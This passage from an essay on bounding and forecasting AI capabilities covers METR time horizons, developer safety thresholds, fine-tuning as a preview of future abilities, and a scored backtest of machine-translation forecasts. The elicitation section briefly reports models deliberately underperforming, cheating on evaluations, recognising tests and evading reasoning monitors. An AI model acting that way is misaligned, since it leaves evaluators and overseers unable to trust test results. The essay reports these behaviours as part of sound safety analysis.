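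According to METR's (2026) analysis of its modelling choices, the suite had only about 230 tasks, the shortest taking one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. The 60-hour limit therefore came from extending the curve to at least twice the length of any task that Opus 4.6 had attempted. The curve is also sensitive to results on very easy tasks, and reasonable alternative modelling choices lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

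Errors in the human completion times add more uncertainty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for these errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Forecasters can therefore trust the trend more than the horizons themselves, but a developer needs the horizon to show that a model is below a threshold.

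Anthropic's own tests had the same problem. Anthropic had used them to rule out the AI Safety Level 4 capability level for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 scored at the top of their range. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher, and they said no. They may well have been right, since they used the model in their work, but outsiders couldn't check their answer, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

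Developers can write harder tests, but the cost grows with the length of the tasks. Having two experts each complete 50 new tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. The tests may also be out of date by the time they are ready. If the longest tasks in a suite are four times a model's current time horizon, and horizons double every four months, later models will reach that length in eight months.

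### Bounds in late 2026

By May 2026 METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures set some upper limit on the models' current research judgement, but it is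 less precise than one from a coding test because it depends on people's opinions of the answers.

Performance on real work provides another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

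These results are a good reason to doubt that the models could replace whole research teams, but they are less useful for ruling out misuse. An agent can fail at an office task because the request was unclear or a tool broke, whereas an attacker can choose a clear goal and keep trying. A model that rarely succeeds in ordinary use could therefore succeed much more often when someone is determined to elicit the capability.

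Outside experts with access to a company's internal data can examine evidence that benchmarks don't provide. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The earlier survey of 16 researchers also relied on employees' impressions, though it asked a different question.

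The public cannot verify most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

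Developers no longer claim that their models fall below every threshold for dangerous capabilities. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes safety documentation in which OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released the model anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

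Once a model has passed a threshold, the argument for releasing it depends on its safeguards. Upper bounds still matter for the next threshold, such as Critical in biology. Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that level but is not confident that it hasn't.

### Fine-tuning as a preview

All these tests measure models that already exist. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when future models would become able to do a task that current ones fail completely. This is hard because scores near chance show no trend to extrapolate, whether or not the later jump comes from the choice of metric. They found that fine-tuning makes scores start to rise in weaker models, and that with more training examples the rise starts in even weaker ones.

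They measured a model's general strength by its pretraining loss, L, which is its average error in predicting text. Lower is better. For each amount of fine-tuning data, they described the task score as flat down to some loss E and rising in a straight line below it:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the score by guessing, and A is the steepness of the rise. They then modelled how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

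E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

They fit k, α and C to the fine-tuned models, then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This predicts the loss at which a general model will begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

In a hypothetical case where α is 1, scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.2 with fine-tuning on 5,120 examples, 2.1 with 640 and 2.0 with 80. Each eightfold cut in data lowers this threshold by 0.1. With 10 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, scores should begin to rise at a loss of 1.9. A forecaster could make this prediction before anyone had trained a model with a loss below 2.0.

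Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a series of openly available models. They fitted the curves to saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter model at different stages of training, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tasks were MMLU, the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.)

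To see how early the method worked, they removed the stronger versions of the small model and repeated the predictions. They compared the compute behind the strongest remaining version with the compute of the first model that could do the task.

| Task | How far ahead the method predicted, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

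Predictions from weaker models than these missed by more than 0.1 nats. One GSM8K prediction also failed even though a prediction from weaker models had succeeded, probably because of noise. If developers increased training compute fourfold every year, the figures in the table would give about a year's warning for MMLU and GSM8K but only six or seven months for the other two. Better training methods would shorten the warning because they let a model reach the same loss with less compute.

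Snell and colleagues also tested the method on a second series of models, OpenLLaMA V2, which was trained on different text and began to do well on MMLU earlier than the first series. They correctly predicted this order from the small models alone.

They then tried a harder case, the APPS programming benchmark, on which even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved 0.16% of problems. Fine-tuning again made performance begin to rise earlier. They predicted that an ordinary LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve these problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model of that size, so they could not check the prediction.

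The APPS case also shows that a tolerance of 0.1 nats can be loose. The predicted starting point was only 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, but reaching it would take more than four times as many parameters. At that scale, a prediction could be off by a factor of two or more in model size and still count as a success.

Snell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested only transformers trained in similar ways, and do not know why fine-tuning has this effect. Fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. They also cite predictions across a thousandfold increase in compute for tasks on which models have already begun to improve, so fourfold is a modest range.

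Contest programming gives a rough idea of how well a specialised system's score predicts the next general model's score when current models already do fairly well. Someone who used o1-ioi, the contest version of o1, to predict o3's performance would have correctly expected a large gain over o1 but underestimated its size.

### Incomplete elicitation and safety margins

A fine-tuned score is also only a lower bound on what the present model can do. More examples, a better training method, more attempts or better tools might raise it, just as better prompting raised GPT-4's scores on medical exams. If a model still fails a dangerous task after fine-tuning, testers have shown only that this amount of effort was not enough, and somebody with more data or skill might succeed.

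METR makes some effort to get a model's best performance before it measures a horizon. Its staff use a small set of practice tasks to choose the software around the model and fix avoidable failures, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, which limits how much they can try.

A safety margin is meant to cover the remaining gap. The developer acts as if a model has reached a threshold when its test score is still some distance below that threshold. The margin has to allow for better elicitation after the test, measurement error, and progress before the next test.

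Suppose a developer decides that a horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous, and measures its model's horizon at 4 hours. It doubles that figure in case elicitation was incomplete, and doubles it again because the next test is four months away and horizons double in that time. (The threshold and these allowances are invented.) The result is 16 hours, well below 40. But if the upper confidence limit is five times the estimate, as it was for Opus 4.6, the calculation starts from 20 hours and ends at 80. The developer then can't rule out the dangerous level, even though the best estimate is a tenth of it.

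Past elicitation gaps can help a developer choose the margin, but not if a model deliberately underperforms, because that gap could be any size. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked for this when evaluating GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

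Such checks may become less reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, so a low score would be weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

### Whether to set such bounds at all

The main argument for setting a bound is that the developer has to decide whether to release the model. Releasing it without estimating its abilities means assuming they are harmless, and waiting for proof would mean never releasing anything. A written bound at least makes the assumption visible. If a user later gets the model to do something the developer had ruled out, everyone learns that the tests were too weak. Stating a bound that can be proved wrong in this way is close to what Carlini asks of people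 who believe in a limit.

Bounds are also more convincing when the gap between the general model and the specialised system is wide. Better prompting might considerably improve the protein structures that general models write unaided and still not make the models a useful substitute for a folding program. But unaided failures rule out very little once a model can call other software, so developers need to test for dangerous abilities with the tools a user could obtain.

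The case against these bounds is that they expire quickly and people easily misread them. People tend to keep repeating that a model "could not" do something after the prompts, tools and training used in the test are out of date. Fine-tuning tests also require good examples of the dangerous work, which may be scarce or unsafe to collect. If the model does have the ability, a better test will not provide reassurance.

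These objections count most against treating a bound as permanent. A developer can instead give the bound an expiry date and name the events that would end it sooner, such as a new base model or a much better way of eliciting the old model's capabilities. With horizons doubling every four months, a bound with a fourfold margin for progress should last no more than eight months.

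## Making and scoring a forecast: machine translation

An upper bound meant to hold until a given date is a forecast, and scoring such forecasts against results shows whether the method works. Machine translation is a good test case because companies and universities built translation systems long before general language models could compete with them. Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) also has people rate many systems' translations of the same texts.

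Suppose a forecaster in December 2022 wants an upper bound on how well general models will translate in the 2025 round. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the task, the language pair, the measure, the date and the tools the general model may use.
2. Record the score of the best specialised system.
3. Estimate the best achievable score from separate evidence.
4. List the ways a general model could beat the specialised system.
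5. Put a probability on its doing so.
6. State the bound as a 90% quantile, a number that the result should exceed only one time in ten.

All the probabilities below are illustrative. They show how the method works, and nobody published them in 2022.

### Choosing a measure that still works in 2025

The 2022 Conference on Machine Translation evaluated systems in June and July and met on 7 and 8 December. Kocmi, Bawden and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Findings of the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT22)*. For translation out of English, raters compared each translated passage with the original and scored it from 0 to 100. They also scored professional human translations without knowing which translations were human. All the machine entries were dedicated translation systems.

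Setting a bound on the raw score would be a mistake, because the scale shifts from year to year. The best human translation from English into Czech scored 91.2 in 2022, 85.4 in 2023 and 84.5 in 2025. The organisers picked harder texts for 2025 and had already changed the rating method. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2024) describes the new method, Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark the errors in a passage before they score it.

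A better measure is the general model's score minus the human translation's score in the same round. In 2022, two human translations of the same English texts into Czech scored 91.2 and 85.1, so the choice of translator alone can change this difference by 6 points. The forecast below uses the higher-scoring human translation.

The forecaster also has to say whether software or people will judge the translations. WMT publishes an early ranking produced by software and later replaces it with one based on people's ratings. According to Slator's *It’s LLMs vs. MT Again in WMT24 Preliminary Results* (2024), the early ranking for 2024 averaged two automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that such rankings may favour systems that write several translations and use a quality metric to choose among them.

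That warning proved right. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse with human raters. Its developers had used similar metrics to train it. The automatic ranking put it first for English into Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that automatic metrics can easily miss.

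The full question is how many points above or below the human translation the best general model will score in WMT's 2025 human evaluation, if the organisers prompt it and it calls no other software.

### The record of 2022 and the room above it

Six language pairs have human ratings in both 2022 and 2025. On these pairs, the best dedicated system of 2022 scored between 2.8 points below the human translation and 0.7 points above it. Commercial online services, which WMT keeps anonymous, held several of the records.

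The best achievable score is harder to estimate. The maximum is 100, but raters disagree, and some will probably mark down even a perfect translation. When pairs of raters scored the same 100 passages, the median correlation between their rankings was 0.49 for Czech and only 0.16 for Chinese.

The most useful evidence comes from translations from English into Croatian. A researcher marked every wrong word in 603 passages. The best dedicated system got 12.8% of its words wrong, while translation students got 2.4% wrong and professionals 0.7%. Yet the ratings for the full evaluation were close, at 92.0 for the system, 92.6 for the students and 93.7 for the professionals.

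The dedicated system made far more errors than the best achievable translation would, but its rating was close to the best achievable, because a nearly flawless translation earned only 1.7 points more. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect even a much better general model to beat the record by no more than about 2 points.

### Ways past the record, and the bound

A general model could pass the record in several ways. Developers could train a much larger model on far more text, including existing translations. The model could use a whole document as context, which helps with names and pronouns. The organisers could put example translations in the prompt. The human translation in 2025 could also be worse than the one in 2022, which would raise the measured lead even if the models had not improved.

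A list from 2022 would probably have left out long written reasoning. In 2025 the organisers left it on for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced 16.4 million tokens for the main test and cost $251 to run. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 3.5 million tokens and cost $32.

From this list, the forecaster gives a 25% chance that a general model will pass the 2022 record and a 10% chance that it will pass it by more than 2 points. The 90% bound is therefore the record plus 2 points. The forecast assumes that the rating scale will continue to compress differences in quality and that general models have trouble beating systems built for the task.

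### How the bounds fared

WMT first included language models in 2023, when the organisers tested GPT-4 with five example translations in its prompt. *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023) reports the ratings. All figures in the table are points above or below the human translation in the same round.

| Pair | Best dedicated system, 2022 | 90% bound for 2025 | GPT-4, 2023 | Best general model, 2025 |
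|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | −0.3 | 1.7 | −3.6 | 4.2 |
| English to Chinese | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| English to Japanese | −2.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −3.4 |
| English to Russian | 0.7 | 2.7 | no ranking | 12.9 |
| English to Ukrainian | −2.8 | −0.8 | no ranking | 3.0 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The bound failed on five of the six pairs. If the pairs were independent and each bound had a 10% chance of failing, five or more failures would happen about once in 18,000 tries. But the pairs are not independent, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best general model on five of them. The result is therefore closer to one large failure than to five separate ones, though it is still strong evidence that 10% was too low.

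A one-year forecast would have done better. In 2023 GPT-4 was below the bound on all four language pairs with a ranking, though it had already passed the 2022 record on two of them.

The Russian result exaggerates the progress. Raters gave the human translation only 70.5 points that year, and nine machine systems had higher averages. Gemini's lead over the best dedicated system of 2025 was 3.2 points, much less than its 12.9-point lead over the human translation. In Japanese, by contrast, the human translation was better than every machine's, which may be why the bound held.

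Forecasters could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the record-holding system from 2022 and running it on the new texts. Raters could then compare its translations directly with those of the new general models, and the quality of the human translation would not matter.

### Languages with little training text

The 2022 round included two languages with very little text: Livonian, a language of Latvia with about 20 near-native speakers, and Yakut, a Siberian language with about 450,000 native speakers. The best dedicated system scored 28.2 points below the human translation from English into Livonian, and 16.7 points below it from Yakut into Russian. Human translators had already done much better than these systems, so the systems' scores were poor upper bounds. Neither language pair was in the 2025 evaluation, so nobody can score a forecast for them.

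The 2025 ratings below differ from early results, which suggested that general models would do worst in such languages. In 2023, Kocmi and colleagues noted that GPT-4 ranked lower when it translated from English into less-represented languages, among which they counted Czech. The first four rows are smaller or low-resource languages, and the last three are languages with much more text.

| Pair, 2025 | Best general model | Best dedicated system | Human |
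|---|---|---|---|
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 72.6 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.3 | 87.5 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| English to Chinese | 86.9 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 85.7 | 89.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 90.0 | 87.3 |

General models led the dedicated systems by 4 to 9 points in the smaller languages and scored close to them in the larger ones. A large general model may be able to use what it has learned from other languages when there is little text to train a dedicated system on. Size may also explain the lead, since many of the dedicated entries kept to the 20-billion-parameter limit of one of WMT's two tracks.

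Scoring systems relative to a human translation can be misleading. In Maasai, Gemini scored higher than the human translation, but both scored under 10 out of 100, and Kocmi and colleagues describe the machine translations as largely unusable. Systems often produced Swahili instead of Maasai. In Icelandic, Gemini scored far above the dedicated systems but 10 points below the human translation.

Dranch (2025) concludes in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that older commercial engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task. This is true of the best language models, but one of the anonymous online services beat Anthropic's Claude 4 in Estonian, Icelandic and Serbian, so the result also depends on which general model is compared.

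### Where dedicated systems came out ahead

A dedicated system can regain the lead after a general model has caught up. GPT-4 shared first place with several dedicated systems in English-to-Chinese translation in 2023. In 2025 a dedicated system called Algharb ranked first alone, 1.5 points ahead of Claude 4, the best general model on this pair. Gemini, which was best or tied for best among the machines on 14 of the 16 language pairs, scored 4.6 points below Algharb.

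Algharb's developers made it by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, a general model from Alibaba. This task-specific work made up for Algharb's much smaller size, as a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 scored 84.0 on the same texts, 4.4 points lower. However, the organisers gave the larger model a generic prompt and switched off its reasoning.

This way of building translation systems had spread quickly. *IKUN for WMT24 General MT Task* describes two systems, built on general models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters, that handled all 11 language pairs in the 2024 round. In 2025 all but one of the outside entries used a generative language model. A forecaster in 2022 would also have been wrong to assume that dedicated systems would remain a separate technology.

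Another entry from 2025 comes close to a controlled test of specialisation. Cohere's general model Command A competed alongside a version tuned for translation. The tuned version usually did better, scoring 6.2 points higher from English into Czech and 2.3 points higher into Ukrainian and Italian, but it scored 1.2 points lower from Czech into German. In Egyptian Arabic it scored 34.6, against 74.0 for the general model, even though it placed higher in the automatic ranking. This is probably because the tuning rewarded what the metrics measure, and the metrics did not penalise the wrong kind of Arabic.

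### Scoring a bound with pinball loss

Counting failures ignores how far each bound was from the result. Pinball loss, a standard score for quantile forecasts, takes this into account. If b is a 90% bound and y is the result, the loss is

- 0.9 × (y − b) when y is above b;
- 0.1 × (b − y) when y is at or below b.

Lower scores are better. With a bound of 80, a result of 88 gives a score of 0.9 × (88 − 80) = 7.2, and a result of 75 gives a score of 0.1 × (80 − 75) = 0.5.

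With these weights, forecasters minimise their expected loss by giving the 90% bound they believe. Raising the bound by one point reduces the loss by 0.9 if the result is above it and increases the loss by 0.1 if the result is below it. If p is the chance that the result is above the bound, raising the bound lowers the expected loss when 0.9p is more than 0.1(1 − p), which is when p is more than 10%, so the expected loss is lowest when p is exactly 10%.

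The same calculation shows why a bound that no result passes can be a poor forecast. A forecast that general models would finish no more than 30 points above the human on every pair would have been right all six times, but its average loss would have been 2.6 points, all of it from setting the bound too high. Such a bound also doesn't help anyone decide whether to hire translators or buy a dedicated system.

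The bounds from the 2022 records did even worse, with an average loss of 3.2. Russian accounts for almost half of the total loss. With a margin of 5 points instead of 2, only two of the six bounds would have failed, and the average loss would have been 1.3. The records were therefore a usable starting point, and most of the error came from adding too small a margin to them.

### The same forecast from a trend

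A trend forecaster needs past scores for general models on the same task. WMT had no such scores in 2022, so the forecaster has to take a trend from elsewhere and guess the starting point.

The best MMLU score rose from 44% to 68% in the year to June 2022, which cut the share of wrong answers by 43%. If general models closed the gap to a perfect translation score at the same rate, about 19% of the gap (0.57³) would remain after three years.

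The starting point is an illustrative guess that the best general model of 2022 would have scored 10 points below the best dedicated system. From English into Czech, it would then have scored 80.9, which is 19.1 points short of 100. After three years, the shortfall would be 3.6 points and the score 96.4, or 5.2 points above the human translation of 2022. Starting 20 points behind instead of 10 would reduce this lead only to 3.4 points, so the rate at which the shortfall shrinks matters more than the starting point. Adding an illustrative margin of 3 points for uncertainty to the 5.2-point lead gives a 90% upper bound of 8.2 points above the human translation.

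| Pair | Result, 2025 | Bound from the 2022 record | Loss | Bound from the trend | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.25 | 8.2 | 0.40 |
| English to Chinese | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.34 | 16.1 | 1.13 |
| English to Japanese | −3.4 | 0.0 | 0.34 | 11.9 | 1.53 |
| English to Russian | 12.9 | 2.7 | 9.18 | 12.2 | 0.63 |
| English to Ukrainian | 3.0 | −0.8 | 3.42 | 11.1 | 0.81 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.62 | 12.7 | 0.99 |
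| Average | | | 3.19 | | 0.92 |

The trend forecast had less than a third of the loss, and only one of its six bounds failed. But its central estimates, which are 3 points below the bounds, were too high on five of the six pairs, by 12 points for Japanese. Its loss was still lower because pinball loss at the 90% level weights a bound that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

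Another weakness of the comparison, shared by all backtests, is that whoever chooses the margins and the borrowed trend already knows the results. A forecaster in 2022 might have picked a benchmark with slower progress, or doubted that a test of exam questions could predict anything about translation. To compare the two methods fairly, forecasters would have to write down both forecasts in advance, for many tasks.

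### Combining the two forecasts

For English into Czech, the two bounds are 1.7 and 8.2. How the forecaster should handle the difference depends on why the smaller one is low.

If separate evidence shows that no system can score above the lower bound, that bound is also the limit of the task, and it overrides the trend. The forecaster then lowers any predicted score above the limit to the limit. For translation, the only such evidence was the compressed Croatian ratings, which were a poor guide to 2025 because that year had a new rating method and harder texts.

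If the lower of the two bounds comes from a belief that general models struggle to beat dedicated ones, that belief may be wrong, and the forecaster should weigh it against the trend. If the forecaster gives each view a weight of one half, the midpoint of the two bounds, about 5.0, is a 73% bound rather than a 90% bound. Under the specialist view, there is almost no chance of a result above 5.0. Under the trend view, the chance is about 54% if the uncertainty follows a bell curve. The combined chance of exceeding the midpoint is half of that, or 27%.

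The correct method is to average the probabilities and then find the number that the result has a 10% chance of exceeding. The specialist view contributes almost nothing at values that high, so with equal weights the combined bound is the number that has a 20% chance of being exceeded under the trend view, which is 7.2. More generally, if the specialist view has weight w, the bound is the number whose chance of being exceeded under the trend view is 0.1/(1 − w). Even with a weight of 80% on the specialist view, the bound for Czech is 5.2, about three times the 1.7 that the specialist view gives alone. The specialist view determines the bound only when its weight is above about 90%.

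With equal weights, the combined forecast has an average loss of 0.98 across all six pairs, slightly worse than the trend's 0.92. Without Russian, where the human translation was weak, the combined forecast does better, at 0.87 against the trend's 0.97. Six related results can't show which weight was right. A forecaster could start from equal weights and shift them as bounds in similar fields hold or fail.
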